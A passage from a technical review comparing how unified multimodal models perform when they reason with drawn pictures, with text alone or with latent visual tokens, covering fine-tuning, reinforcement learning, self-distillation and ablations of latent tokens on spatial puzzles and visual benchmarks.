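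If the model does use the encoding, a drawing of the maze would only repeat information it already has. The same could be partly true of other puzzles, but Wu and colleagues probed only mazes, so their results don't show whether BAGEL encodes a half-unfolded sheet.

### A text-only model and reinforcement learning

Unified models often do worse than their base models even when they don't draw, so the text-trained copies of BAGEL could have been a weak baseline. As a control, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same verbal and implicit solutions. This model cannot draw and is built on the same Qwen2.5 language model as BAGEL. On paper folding, cube views and object manipulation, it performed about as well as the text-trained BAGEL and worse than BAGEL with pictures.

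This makes a weakness specific to BAGEL unlikely, but it does not show how a model that reasons much better in text would compare. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% on object manipulation without drawing or special training, nine points more than BAGEL scored after training with pictures.

Text solutions might also need more than imitation, since much of the recent progress in text reasoning has come from reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuned models on the same three tasks, with 16 attempts per question and a reward for correct final answers. All the models improved, but the gap between visual and text reasoning remained. For BAGEL with pictures, they trained only the text steps and penalized any drift in its image generation. Other methods reward the images as well.

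Reinforcement learning sometimes made the models write their grids in an invalid format, so it may not have tested verbal tracking fairly. Wu and colleagues therefore measured the fidelity of cube views before reinforcement learning and the accuracy on different stack sizes after it, so the two measurements come from different versions of the models.

### How strong was the text side?

Wu and colleagues did not train a model with verbal tracking for object manipulation or ball tracking, reasoning that a model without tools cannot locate objects exactly or do the arithmetic reliably. That may be true, but it means they compared pictures on these tasks only with solutions that keep no explicit record of the state. Object manipulation is also the task where pictures appeared to help most. A simple text condition could have used rough descriptions, such as "the ball leaves the middle of the bottom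 wall, heading up and to the left", which need no arithmetic. Some implicit solutions probably contain such remarks anyway, since Wu and colleagues concede that the border between implicit and verbal tracking is hard to draw.

The way the solutions were written may also favour pictures. For ball tracking and Sokoban, ByteDance's Seed 1.6 wrote the text by explaining what changes between neighbouring frames, and the verbal version for Sokoban is this text with the frames removed. Text written to accompany pictures is probably not the best text for solving the problem without them. The solutions for the rooms task came from a model that used another BAGEL model to generate new views, so their reasoning centres on looking at those views.

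A strong text reasoner would try several approaches, check its work and go back when something failed. The Sokoban solutions include deliberate detours into walls followed by backtracking, but the folding solutions follow one fixed procedure. The experiments show that pictures improve this procedure for a seven-billion-parameter model. They don't show whether pictures would improve on the best text reasoning such a model could learn.

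### One picture per solution

Gu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the same base model but drew much less. Each of their interleaved solutions has text, then one picture, then text again. Their 24,990 training questions cover four tasks:

- **Route finding:** the picture shows the route as a red line across a Frozen Lake grid.
- **Jigsaw:** the picture shows the pieces in a proposed arrangement.
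- **Visual search:** the picture has a red box around the object in question.
- **Charts:** the picture highlights the relevant bars.

For each task, the researchers trained one copy of BAGEL on text solutions, one on the pictures alone and one on the interleaved solutions. GPT-4.1 wrote the text. The tests marked "new" in the table differ from the training data in source or format.

| Test | BAGEL, untrained | Text | Pictures | Interleaved |
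|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route finding | 0.8% | 49.2% | 85.5% | 86.7% |
| Jigsaw | 35.0% | 63.5% | 61.3% | 73.8% |
| Jigsaw, choosing a missing corner (new) | 67.3% | 68.7% | 47.3% | 73.3% |
| Visual search (new) | 55.5% | 56.0% | 58.6% | 63.9% |
| Charts | 62.1% | 81.7% | 73.1% | 79.8% |
| Fine visual details, after training on charts (new) | 70.3% | 76.3% | 73.0% | 82.7% |

Interleaved solutions scored highest on every test except charts, where the text already names the relevant bars and values, so highlighting them adds nothing. Gu and colleagues conclude that text and pictures help most when each contributes something the other lacks. In Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought, a method from Li and colleagues, a fine-tuned model draws the board after each move. Gu and colleagues criticize this method because its text only labels the moves and so repeats what the pictures show.

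Gu and colleagues' three new tests also bear on transfer, which Wu and colleagues examined mainly through larger cube stacks. Interleaved training beat text training by 5 to 8 points on all three tests, but some of these margins depend on how the answers were generated. The table shows answers from a single pass with no randomness. When Gu and colleagues instead sampled one answer with some randomness, the text-trained model rose from 56.0% to 61.3% on visual search, and the two models tied at 65.3% on the missing-corner jigsaw.

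They also trained one model, ThinkMorph, on all four tasks together. It beat the original BAGEL on all nine of their tests, including by 8 points on SAT, a spatial reasoning test, and by 12 on BLINK, a collection of visual perception questions. They don't report results on these wider tests for a copy trained on text solutions to the same questions, so the gains show that the training transferred but not that the pictures were responsible. BAGEL also started well behind comparable models on some of the tests. Even after its training, ThinkMorph scored 67.0% on the visual search test, against 76.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with no extra training.

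ThinkMorph sometimes drew kinds of pictures that were missing from its training data, most often a close-up of part of the image. Gu and colleagues also tested models trained only on interleaved solutions, using questions about fine visual details. The models answered 5.3% of these questions in text alone, and 81% of those answers were correct, compared with 74% when the models had to draw for the same questions.

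### The cost of the extra picture

An interleaved answer to the missing-corner jigsaw took 1,073 tokens on average, three times as many as a text answer. Gu and colleagues tested whether text answers could perform as well with more resources.

The text-trained model did not improve when given four times as many training examples, scoring 47.2% on route finding and 55.5% on visual search. Every model then got several attempts at each question. On route finding, eight text answers scored 56.8%, far below the 87.2% for a single interleaved answer, so extra attempts in text did not close the gap.

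The jigsaw comparison is closer. Four interleaved answers scored 70.0% and eight text answers 68.0%. Gu and colleagues describe the interleaved answers as a more efficient use of computation, but by their own figures these took 4,269 tokens and the text answers 2,879. When token counts were similar, text did slightly better: four text answers (1,424 tokens) scored 67.3% and one interleaved answer (1,073 tokens) 65.3%. Wu and colleagues did not compare their text and picture models using equal amounts of computation.

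### Why the two studies disagree about routes

Gu and colleagues' largest gain is on a grid puzzle, while Wu and colleagues found no benefit from pictures on such puzzles. Both groups fine-tuned BAGEL on thousands of grid problems, so their results probably differ because of the solutions in their training data.

In Wu and colleagues' maze solutions, the model chooses each move in text and uses the picture only to record the route so far, which it can apparently do internally. In Gu and colleagues' solutions, the text describes the layout, the picture shows the complete route to the goal, and the remaining text lists the moves along it. The model therefore has to find the route while it draws. The copy trained on pictures alone scored 85.5%, against 86.7% for the interleaved copy, which suggests that drawing solved the puzzle and the text added little. DiffThinker, the image model that He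 and colleagues trained to draw whole solutions, also finds routes by drawing, in much larger mazes.

Wu and colleagues' theory does not cover this use of pictures, because drawing a whole route replaces a sequence of written decisions with a different computation.

The text solutions also differ. Wu and colleagues used templates that list the exact coordinates of every turn, whereas Gu and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to solve the problem step by step. GPT-4.1 may have described the grids loosely or reasoned badly about them, and four times as many solutions of the same quality would not fix that. A test with Wu and colleagues' text solutions and Gu and colleagues' route pictures on the same mazes would show how much each difference matters.

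Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought suggests that even pictures used only for bookkeeping can help when there is enough to keep track of. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B, which represents pictures as tokens, on three spatial tasks that involve working out where a sequence of moves leads. They added a training loss that penalizes a wrong image token more the further it is from the right one, instead of treating all errors as equally bad. This made the drawings more coherent and accurate. The method was competitive with text reasoning and held up better on the more complex problems. Gu and colleagues found little sign that its benefits extend beyond the kinds of puzzle used in training.

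### Why training changes the result

In MentisOculi, perfect pictures raised Gemini's image versions only to the level of their text counterparts on paper folding. But BAGEL, a much smaller model, benefited from its own imperfect pictures on a folding task after fine-tuning on about 2,400 worked examples.

Fine-tuning can correct the errors in both drawing and reading pictures that hold back an off-the-shelf model. Wu and colleagues trained their model on folding pictures rendered by programs, so it learned to draw from correct examples, and the text after each picture showed it what to read there. The training puzzles also came from the same generator as the test puzzles. Zeller and colleagues tested their models on unfamiliar puzzles, with only a prompt to tell them what to draw.

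Training does not guarantee a benefit, since latent tokens did not help Zeller and colleagues' models even after training on parking puzzles. But those models did not draw pictures, and the tilted cars in the puzzles are harder to draw than a sheet of squares.

By the break-even rule, drawing is also more likely to help seven-billion-parameter models, because they reason poorly in text and a bad drawing can't lower their accuracy much. Gemini 3 Flash solved 99.3% of Sokoban problems by reasoning in text, so pictures could raise its accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

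Neither Wu and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model. The gains they report could grow with model size, because larger models draw more faithfully, or shrink, because larger models also reason better in text.

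## Rewarding the images, and training with images but answering in text

Reinforcement learning trains a model on several of its own attempts at a problem instead of on worked solutions. A program checks each final answer, and an update makes the steps of the better attempts more likely. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used version, each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

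If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt accordingly.

In a model like BAGEL, training with rewards works for words but not directly for pictures. The training update can change the probability of each word, but the model produces a picture through many small denoising steps and never computes a probability for the finished image. Developers have therefore usually applied the reward to text alone, as Wu and colleagues did with BAGEL. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind Visual Sketchpad, call such training half-optimized in *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process*. *UniGRPO* (2026) rewards both text and images, but only when a model expands a prompt and then draws one picture.

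If only the text is rewarded, nothing trains the model to draw what its later steps will need, though it could learn to read its drawings, because the reward applies to the text after the picture. But an attempt that ignores a bad picture and guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that uses a good picture. On visual-search problems, Chen and Huang (2026), in *SelfThinker*, found almost no correlation (0.022) between how much each generated picture raised the probability of the correct answer and whether the attempt ended in the right answer. A final-answer reward would therefore give little guidance on which pictures to draw. This problem could help explain why drawn and written moves so often disagreed in MentisOculi, and why most of the open unified models that Zhu and colleagues tested could not use even a correct grid.

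### Three attempts to train the drawing

Three systems from mid-2026 extend the training to the pictures. BRAID, from Hu and colleagues, treats text and images as steps in one decision process. MoTiF, described in *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking*, trains each transition between text and image. In *Breaking Dual Bottlenecks*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a model to choose how many pictures to draw.

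| System | Base model | Algorithm for the pictures | Tests | Multi-step planning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAID | BAGEL | DiffusionNFT | Seven sets of visual questions | No |
| MoTiF | BAGEL | Flow-GRPO | Sokoban, mazes, object manipulation, ball tracking | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Emu3.5 | GRPO | Image generation and editing | No |

None of the three comparisons includes the base model trained on the same problems to reason only in text, so the gain over a text-only control is unknown. The closest substitutes are versions of each system with a part removed.

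### BRAID

BRAID lets the model draw up to three pictures per attempt. The advantage from the final answer applies to every piece of text and every picture in the attempt. For text, the update is ordinary GRPO. For a picture, Hu and colleagues convert the advantage into a number r between 0 and 1 and minimize

r · ‖v⁺ − (ε − x)‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − (ε − x)‖²

where x is the picture the model drew, ε is noise, and ε − x is the direction between them that an image model learns to predict. The prediction v⁺ lies a short way from the old model's prediction towards the new model's, and v⁻ lies equally far on the opposite side. When r is close to 1, the loss pulls the new model towards drawing this picture again. When r is close to 0, it pushes the model away, and at one half the two effects cancel.

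A single reward for the whole attempt cannot identify which picture helped, so GPT-5.2 also grades each one from 1 to 10 on four criteria. It judges whether the model carried out the right visual operation, stayed true to the input image, added useful evidence and avoided anything misleading. These are the average scores on the seven sets of questions:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| BAGEL | 59.46% |
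| After supervised fine-tuning on mixed text and images | 61.99% |
| Then rewarding only the text (the model still draws) | 62.10% |
| Rewarding text and pictures, without GPT-5.2's grades | 62.68% |
| Full BRAID | 65.19% |

Rewarding the text alone added almost nothing to fine-tuning, while the full system added 3.2 points. This supports the claim that the missing image reward was limiting training. But other training choices mattered as much. The average fell to 61.93%, slightly below the fine-tuned model, when Hu and colleagues used larger updates, and to about 63% when they stopped reusing some of the fine-tuning problems in the reward stage. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which cannot generate images, scored 62.11% without any of this training.

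The questions are mostly about depth, position or small details, not sequences of moves. In one, BRAID has to read the number plate of a police van. It draws a red box around the correct plate, misreads the characters in one attempt, and still picks the right option. The versions with parts removed drew distorted or invented details but also answered correctly. The full version drew better in this example, but better drawing wasn't needed to answer the question.

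### MoTiF

*Bridging Modal Isolation* starts with the example of a maze in which the model plans a route in text, then draws a path that runs through walls. The model then writes that the path is clear and the maze is solved. The paper calls this modal isolation because text and images alternate without informing each other.

MoTiF's training target compares three versions of the puzzle state at each picture: the state the text asked for (w₁), the state in the drawing (w₂) and the state that the next piece of text reads off the drawing (w₃). With d as a measure of the difference between two states, the total loss over a chain is

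Σ [ α · d(w₁, w₂) + β · d(w₂, w₃) ]

The α term covers generation errors and the β term covers interpretation errors. In practice, a language model judges both.

The training has two stages. To improve how BAGEL reads pictures, the researchers take correct solutions and replace one picture in each with a wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then writes text that points out the mistake and either continues from what the picture should have shown or asks for a new drawing. BAGEL trains on these solutions without a loss on the wrong pictures, so it does not learn to draw them. To improve how it draws, the model receives the beginning of a correct solution, up to a drawing instruction, and draws 16 candidates. A judge model passes or fails each one. Flow-GRPO uses these verdicts to update the model, treating the denoising steps as a series of decisions, much as GRPO treats words. Neither stage uses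 a reward for the final answer.

The researchers trained a separate model for each puzzle:

| Puzzle | BAGEL | After the reading stage | After the drawing stage | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.67% | 43.65% | 50.00% | 85.71% |
| Maze | 10.13% | 67.09% | 70.57% | 97.47% |
| Object manipulation | 45.33% | 87.67% | 90.67% | 93.33% |
| Ball tracking | 29.33% | 70.33% | 72.67% | 77.33% |
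| Average | 25.37% | 67.19% | 70.98% | 88.46% |

About 42 of the 46 points BAGEL gained came before it received any reward for its pictures. But the reading stage also trained BAGEL on thousands of worked solutions to the same kind of puzzle. The results don't include a copy trained on the uncorrupted solutions, so we can't tell how much the deliberate mistakes contributed.

The gain from the drawing stage, which averaged 3.8 points and was largest on Sokoban (6.3), is easier to attribute. Rewarding the drawing improved the pictures, and the judge's score for how well they matched their instructions rose from 64.7 to 70.9. The model still misread its own pictures about as often, and the judge's score for how well the model read them in its text slipped from 65.5 to 64.5.

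### Choosing how much to draw

Emu3.5 represents pictures as tokens, so Liu and colleagues could apply GRPO to words and images alike. Their model can draw once, criticize and redraw the result, or split a request into several edits. It first learns these options from more than 50,000 examples. In the reward stage, a language model grades the final picture and the intermediate text, and the best attempts in each group receive a bonus:

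bonus = fewest pictures in any of the best attempts / pictures in this attempt

If one picture was enough, an equally good attempt with three pictures gets only a third of the bonus. The bonus led the model to make fewer pictures with little loss of quality. The average per request was 2.45 after fine-tuning. It fell to 1.56 after the reward stage with the bonus and rose to 2.73 without it. On KRIS-Bench, a test of image editing that requires some knowledge or reasoning, the score rose from 73.75 for Emu3.5 to 79.16 after fine-tuning and 80.18 after the reward stage.

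Because every test asks for a picture as the final product, there is no natural text-only control, and the results do not show whether the model can identify when a drawing would help it solve a puzzle. *Model Guides You How to Draw* (2026) addresses the related problem of when to use pictures in mathematical reasoning. *UniVR* (2026) removes the text and rewards chains of pictures for logical consistency and physical plausibility.

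### Learning from pictures without drawing them

All three systems draw when they answer. But pictures can also change what a model learns, and that benefit may remain when the model stops drawing. Two differences separate these effects:

training-time benefit = accuracy in text after training with pictures − accuracy in text after training on text alone

answer-time benefit = accuracy with drawing − accuracy in text, for the same trained model

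The main fine-tuning experiments on BAGEL compare a picture-trained model that draws with a text-trained model that does not. This comparison combines the effect of training on pictures with the effect of drawing while answering. Switching off drawing in the picture-trained model separates the two effects.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-OPSD*, tested ThinkMorph, the version of BAGEL that Gu and colleagues had trained on mixed solutions. It averaged 70.63% on nine benchmarks when it drew pictures while answering and 69.90% when it answered without them, so it seems to keep most of what it gained from training with pictures when it doesn't draw. Drawing helped more on the four puzzles in *Bridging Modal Isolation*, where ThinkMorph scored 36.1% with pictures and 31.7% without, though on Sokoban it did better without them.

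ThinkMorph took 142.8 seconds per problem when it drew pictures, while the text-only model that Li and colleagues trained to replace it took 10.0 seconds. They used on-policy self-distillation, which *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) describes for ordinary text problems. The method starts with two copies of the same model, called the teacher and the student. The student receives only the problem, while the teacher also receives extra help. In the text version, this is the reference solution. In Visual-OPSD, Li and colleagues' version, it is helper pictures, such as a maze with the route drawn in. The student writes an answer, the teacher assigns its own probabilities to each word of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Thinking Without Images* (2026) applies the same idea but gives the teacher close-ups of the relevant part of a photograph.

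The student averaged 74.03%, 3.4 points above ThinkMorph when it drew and 4.1 points above ThinkMorph when it reasoned in text. On VSP, a maze-planning benchmark, the student scored 85.8%, 10 points above ThinkMorph when it drew, although the test had only 120 problems.

Li and colleagues also report a gain of 10.28 points over text-only fine-tuning, with a gain of 36.7 points on VSP. That comparison is less even, because the text-only copy started from BAGEL, while the student started from ThinkMorph, which had already trained with pictures. The content of the pictures clearly mattered. When the teacher received random noise instead of helper pictures, the student beat the text-only copy by only 0.40 points and, by these figures, averaged about 64%, nearly six points below the ThinkMorph it started from. But a maze with the correct route drawn in contains the solution, so the student may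 have gained as much from seeing answers as from seeing them in visual form.

### SelfThinker and the model's own pictures

Chen and Huang's SelfThinker replaces those prepared pictures with ones the model draws. ThinkMorph makes six attempts at each training problem, with one picture in each. A frozen copy then scores every picture v by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer:

u(v) = log p(answer | problem, v) − log p(answer | problem)

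A positive score means the picture makes the answer more likely. Chen and Huang also score six pictures drawn for other problems, to measure how much an irrelevant picture changes the probability. They keep the best of the model's pictures if its score is higher than the second-highest of those six. This rule selected a picture for 1,092 of 1,500 visual-search problems, in which the model must name the colour or shape of one object among several. When no correct answer is available, the majority answer of the six attempts can take its place.

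On mazes, ThinkMorph's own pictures lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 9.1 on average. The selected pictures raised it by 2.0, making the answer about seven times as likely. A program's drawing of the correct route raised it by only 0.6, but this comparison favours the selected pictures because each was the best of six. The scores suggest that most of ThinkMorph's maze drawings would mislead it, but it sometimes draws one it can use.

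The teacher then receives the selected pictures as extra input during self-distillation, and the finished model answers in text. The table compares versions of the model that trained on the visual-search problems and differ only in the teacher's input.

| Teacher's extra input | VSP mazes | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkMorph before this training | 1.2% | 52.7% |
| No picture | 3.3% | 60.7% |
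| Random noise | 13.2% | 61.8% |
| Own pictures, selected by majority answer | 13.0% | 63.4% |
| Own pictures, selected by correct answer | 15.8% | 64.0% |

Eight of the 11.3 points gained came from self-distillation with no picture. When ThinkMorph cannot draw, it often stops at the marker that starts a drawing, and on five of the benchmarks it gave a final answer to only 32% to 73% of the questions. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish an answer in text. Chen and Huang respond that accuracy also rose on questions ThinkMorph did answer, from 35% to 67% on V*, a test of finding small details in photographs. On a stricter version of V* with short answers, SelfThinker scored 67.0% and the noise and no-picture versions scored about 51%, so the pictures seem to have improved visual search.

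The 64.0% average was also the best of 13 training runs. The runs averaged 62.4%, only 0.6 points above the noise version's score.

The maze result is weak evidence that the model learned to plan from its pictures. Noise accounts for most of the rise, and a version trained on maze pictures instead of visual-search pictures solved only 2.0% of the VSP mazes. Li and colleagues got a much higher VSP score, but with a different number of mazes and with helper pictures prepared in advance.

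SelfThinker shows how drawing can become redundant. On its visual-search training problems, ThinkMorph scored 45.9% with a selected picture in view and 39.7% without one. After distillation, the scores were 99.0% and 98.9%. A version trained only on mazes also scored the same with and without the picture, at 92.9%.

### Facts that a model can draw but not state

*Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured a benefit of training models to generate images, but for knowledge instead of planning. The researchers invented 350 facts, such as the number on a fictional player's jersey, and trained three unified models to draw them. The captions named the player but never gave the number. The models then answered questions about the facts in text, without seeing a picture.

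Training only on drawing did little to improve the text answers. The models averaged 9% to 20% accuracy in text, around the 16% expected from guessing, although they drew 31% to 61% of the facts correctly. SenseNova-U1 drew the right jersey number 88% of the time but never gave it correctly in words.

Li and colleagues then trained the models on mixed examples for half of the facts and tested them in text on the other half. In each mixed example, a model draws the object, looks at the drawing and answers. GLM-Omni, one of the three models, reached 26.86% accuracy on the 175 test facts (47 correct), compared with 12.57% when the extra examples contained only questions and answers. When the researchers kept the mixed examples but removed the loss on their images, accuracy fell to 13.71% (24 correct). Practice at drawing within an answer therefore helped the model put visual knowledge into words,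 but the test did not require planning a sequence of moves.

Drawing at answer time raised accuracy further. When GLM-Omni drew the object before answering, its accuracy rose from 26.86% to 41.14%, and the other two models gained 3 and 6 points. On jersey numbers, GLM-Omni rose from 0% to 36%. The model had learned these facts only from images, so drawing could recover information that it failed to give when answering in text alone.

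## Latent visual tokens and whether answers depend on them

Latent visual tokens could give a model some of the benefit of drawing with a small fraction of the computation, since Mirage uses only four of them in place of a picture. Nobody can check the tokens by eye, so several teams have tested them indirectly by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes.

### How Mirage learns its tokens

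Yang and colleagues built Mirage from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and prepared a helper image for each training problem. For a maze from VSP, the image was the map with a red arrow along a correct route. For a jigsaw, it was the puzzle with one of the two candidate pieces pasted into the gap. For a question about turning the camera, a video model generated the view after the turn. A larger language model then received the question, the correct answer and the helper image, and wrote a short line of reasoning around the image.

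Training starts from the helper images. The model's own encoder turns each one into many patch vectors, and averaging reduces these to four target vectors, ê₁ to ê₄. Mirage learns to write the reasoning text and, where the picture would go, to produce hidden states h₁ to h₄ that point in the same directions as the targets. The loss for each token is in effect

1 − cos(êⱼ, hⱼ)

which is zero when the two vectors point the same way.

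Yang and colleagues then drop this loss and train only on the text. Mirage now generates its own four vectors, and the text after them has to lead to the right answer. Because the vectors are continuous hidden states, the training signal from the text can pass back through them and adjust them. They no longer have to resemble any picture. Finally, the researchers train the model through reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a reward for a correct answer and a small extra one for the right format.

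The helper images are useful to a model that can see them. When Yang and colleagues supplied them as ordinary input, fine-tuned models solved nearly 100% of problems in both maze tasks. But the planning image already contains the route, and four averaged vectors may be too coarse to preserve it, because averaging over many cells can blur which ones the arrow crosses.

### Other ways to build the tokens

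The main alternatives differ in where the targets come from and in whether the model feeds its hidden states back to itself:

- **LVR** (Latent Visual Reasoning) takes its targets from the input image. The encoder processes the whole picture, and the model learns to reproduce the vectors for the region that matters to the question.
- **LanteRn** encodes a crop of that region separately and averages the result down to a few vectors, much as Mirage does.
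- **Monet** uses a teacher. One model trains on text mixed with image crops, and its hidden states become the targets for a student that has to manage without the crops.
- **ILVR** (Interleaved Latent Visual Reasoning) generates several blocks of tokens in one answer, with targets from a slowly updated copy of itself.
- **Latent Sketchpad** belongs to a neighbouring group of methods that turn visual reasoning into visible sketches.
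- **Mull-Tokens**, from Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues, are special vocabulary items that follow the question, 20 of them by default. The transformer computes their hidden states together and does not feed one into the next, which is faster and avoids a build-up of errors.

Mull-Tokens also differ in their training. In a warm-up stage, each token sits just before one step of a worked solution. If the step is a word, the token learns to predict it. If the step is a picture, the token's hidden state learns to match the encoder's vector for it. The tokens can therefore carry either kind of content. After the warm-up, the model trains only on final answers, without the worked steps.

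### The reported gains

Yang and colleagues first reported Mirage's main results in June 2025. The table gives accuracy on two maze tasks with 400 test problems each. The model predicts where a given list of moves leads in one task and plans the moves in the other.

| Training | Following moves | Planning moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 6% |
| Answers only | 83% | 72% |
| Answers only, with latent tokens | 86% | 76% |
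| Written reasoning | 84% | 47% |
| Written reasoning, with latent tokens | 87% | 58% |
| Written reasoning and reinforcement learning | 85% | 51% |
| Written reasoning, latent tokens and reinforcement learning | 89% | 60% |

Latent tokens raised planning accuracy by 11 points when the model also reasoned in writing. But written reasoning was a weak baseline. A model trained only on answers solved 72% of the problems, well above Mirage's 60% after all three training stages. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model picked up flaws from the machine-written explanations, and that tasks of this kind may gain little from explicit reasoning. Adding latent tokens to the answers-only model raised its accuracy to 76%, but with 400 problems the four-point gap could be chance.

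About half of Mirage's 11-point gain on planning does not depend on pictures. The model still reached 52% when Yang and colleagues skipped the first training stage, so that its tokens never had to match a helper image. Skipping the second stage instead left it at 21%. On the other tasks, Mirage gained one to three points over the best text-only version of the 7B model.

Ray and colleagues compared several kinds of training on the same base model. These are the averages over four benchmarks of spatial questions about images and video:

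| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.3% |
| Answers only | 50.9% |
| Written reasoning | 48.9% |
| Written reasoning with latent tokens, as in Mirage | 50.5% |
| Mull-Tokens, no warm-up | 48.5% |
| Mull-Tokens, warm-up on text | 51.9% |
| Mull-Tokens, warm-up on text and images | 53.9% |

The Mirage-style model beat written reasoning but not the answers-only model. It rarely switched to latent tokens, and its accuracy on BLINK fell by about two points when a prompt made it use them. Mull-Tokens beat answers-only training by three points on average and by 15 on BLINK's jigsaw questions. The jigsaw gain rose to 16 points after reinforcement learning. However, written reasoning with reinforcement learning achieved most of that gain, solving 72.0% of the jigsaws against 74.7% for Mull-Tokens, a difference of four questions out of 150.

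*CoVA-SFT* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) applies latent visual tokens to problems posed in text, such as seating plans, logic puzzles and questions about graphs. The team had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 51,904 worked solutions with 222,046 diagrams, then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to produce 128 latent tokens in place of each diagram.

| Model | Tables | Layouts | Graphs | Games | Maths | Average |
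|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking, text only | 80.3% | 76.3% | 46.5% | 25.5% | 27.3% | 51.2% |
| The same model family after CoVA-SFT training | 47.2% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 20.0% | 8.5% | 38.2% |
| MathCanvas, with explicit images | 14.0% | 22.0% | 35.3% | 0.5% | 12.3% | 16.8% |

The latent model averages more than twice the score of the best model that works with explicit images. It also leads on graphs, where the best text-only score was 57.0%, from a related model. But in the other four categories it scored lower than the model it started from. Wu and colleagues suggest that a graph's connections are tedious to keep restating in words, whereas symbols already work well for mathematics. They did not train a text-only copy on the same graph problems, so the graph result lacks that control.

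### Tokens that barely vary

These gains don't show what the tokens do. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from those behind Visual-OPSD and STARE, studied this with causal mediation analysis in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*. The method treats reasoning as a chain from the input to the latent tokens to the answer. If the tokens carry the reasoning, changing the input should change the tokens, and changing the tokens should change the answer.

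To test the first link, Li and colleagues ran Monet and LVR on 100 questions from five benchmarks and Mirage on mazes. They measured the cosine similarity between tokens at the same position in different answers, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. The tokens were nearly alike across questions and kinds of task, and they grew more alike later in a block. LVR's tokens were almost identical by the second position and Monet's by the fifth, while Mirage's varied little throughout. The hidden states behind ordinary written reasoning stayed clearly different from one another.

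*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (May 2026) compares the tokens the models generated with the correct tokens, computed from the helper images for 300 questions. The researchers checked which correct token each generated one resembled most. It was the right one at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 0.3% by chance. The mismatch arises partly because errors build up as each token feeds into the next. When LVR received correct tokens for the first few positions, the later tokens it generated were closer to the correct ones.

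Highly similar tokens can still carry information, because vectors can share a large common part and differ in a small part that matters. Monet's correct tokens, for example, are 0.96 similar to one another. The second link, from tokens to answer, is therefore more important than the first.

### Replacing the tokens

Li and colleagues overwrote all of Monet's latent tokens with the same fixed vector. Accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.3% on V* and fell from 71.1% to 70.1% on HRBench-4K, which asks about small details in very large images.

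They tested a wider set of replacements for the latent tokens on Mirage's maze-planning data. The finished model solved 77.0% of the mazes with its own tokens, 77.2% with a fixed vector in their place, 76.7% with noise added to them, and 76.2% when noise of a similar size replaced them entirely. Only values close to zero cut accuracy sharply, to 35.5%, and the model then began repeating itself. This looks like a failure to generate the answer text rather than the loss of a useful image.

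*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* reports the same test on LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn, under four conditions. The researchers replaced the latent tokens with tokens from a crop of an unrelated image, with random noise or with zeros, or removed them by closing the latent block as soon as it opened. The table gives accuracy on 3,000 questions from VisCoT, a dataset marking the image region that answers each question. Three of the four models were trained mainly on VisCoT.

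| Tokens in the block | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62% | 73% | 83% | 83% |
| From an unrelated image | 64% | 73% | 82% | 81% |
| Noise | 61% | 74% | 82% | 82% |
| Zeros | 59% | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| None | 60% | 78% | 82% | 83% |
| Correct tokens | 63% | 77% | 83% | 86% |

The researchers argue that if even one uninformative replacement for a model's latent visual tokens keeps its accuracy the same, the model did not need the information in those tokens. They found at least one such replacement for every model on VisCoT, BLINK and V*. In a stricter statistical check, no model's own tokens significantly beat all four replacements on any benchmark. This check would miss small effects on the 191 V* questions and 265 BLINK questions, but it is less likely to miss them on the 3,000 VisCoT questions.

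Some replacements did lower accuracy. On GQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions about photographs, one version of Monet scored 70.2% with its own tokens and 69.8% with tokens from an unrelated image. Its accuracy fell to 41.7% with noise and 33.1% with no tokens. This version needs something that looks like a normal latent token in that position, but the token can come from the wrong picture.

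### Correct tokens and why models ignore them

The models might ignore their tokens only because the tokens are bad. Oracle latents, which are tokens computed from the correct helper image, test this as oracle images do for drawings. Using them in place of the models' own tokens raised scores by zero to four points (bottom row of the table). LVR did slightly better with no tokens than with correct ones.

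*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* attributes this to the training data. In VisCoT, the helper image is a crop of the input, so the latent tokens are a blurred copy of something the model can already see, and nothing during training pushes the model to use them. To check this, the researchers trained a second copy of LanteRn with meaningless placeholders, called pause tokens, in place of the latent ones. Both copies scored 79%, even though the first had correct latent tokens at test time.

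They then changed the data so that the answers would depend on the tokens. First they blanked out the relevant region of the input image and kept the crop as the helper image. A model trained this way scored 75% with the correct tokens and between 59% and 61% when the tokens were replaced. So a model can learn to rely on latent tokens when they contain information that is not available elsewhere in its input.

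The other test is closer to real visual reasoning. The model sees a Tetris-like shape, a rotated copy of it and another shape, and has to pick the option that shows the second shape after the same rotation. These are the results on 400 problems with four options each:

| Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct tokens | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
| From an unrelated helper image | 30% |
| Noise | 26% |
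| Zeros | 25% |
| Separate model trained with pause tokens | 34% |

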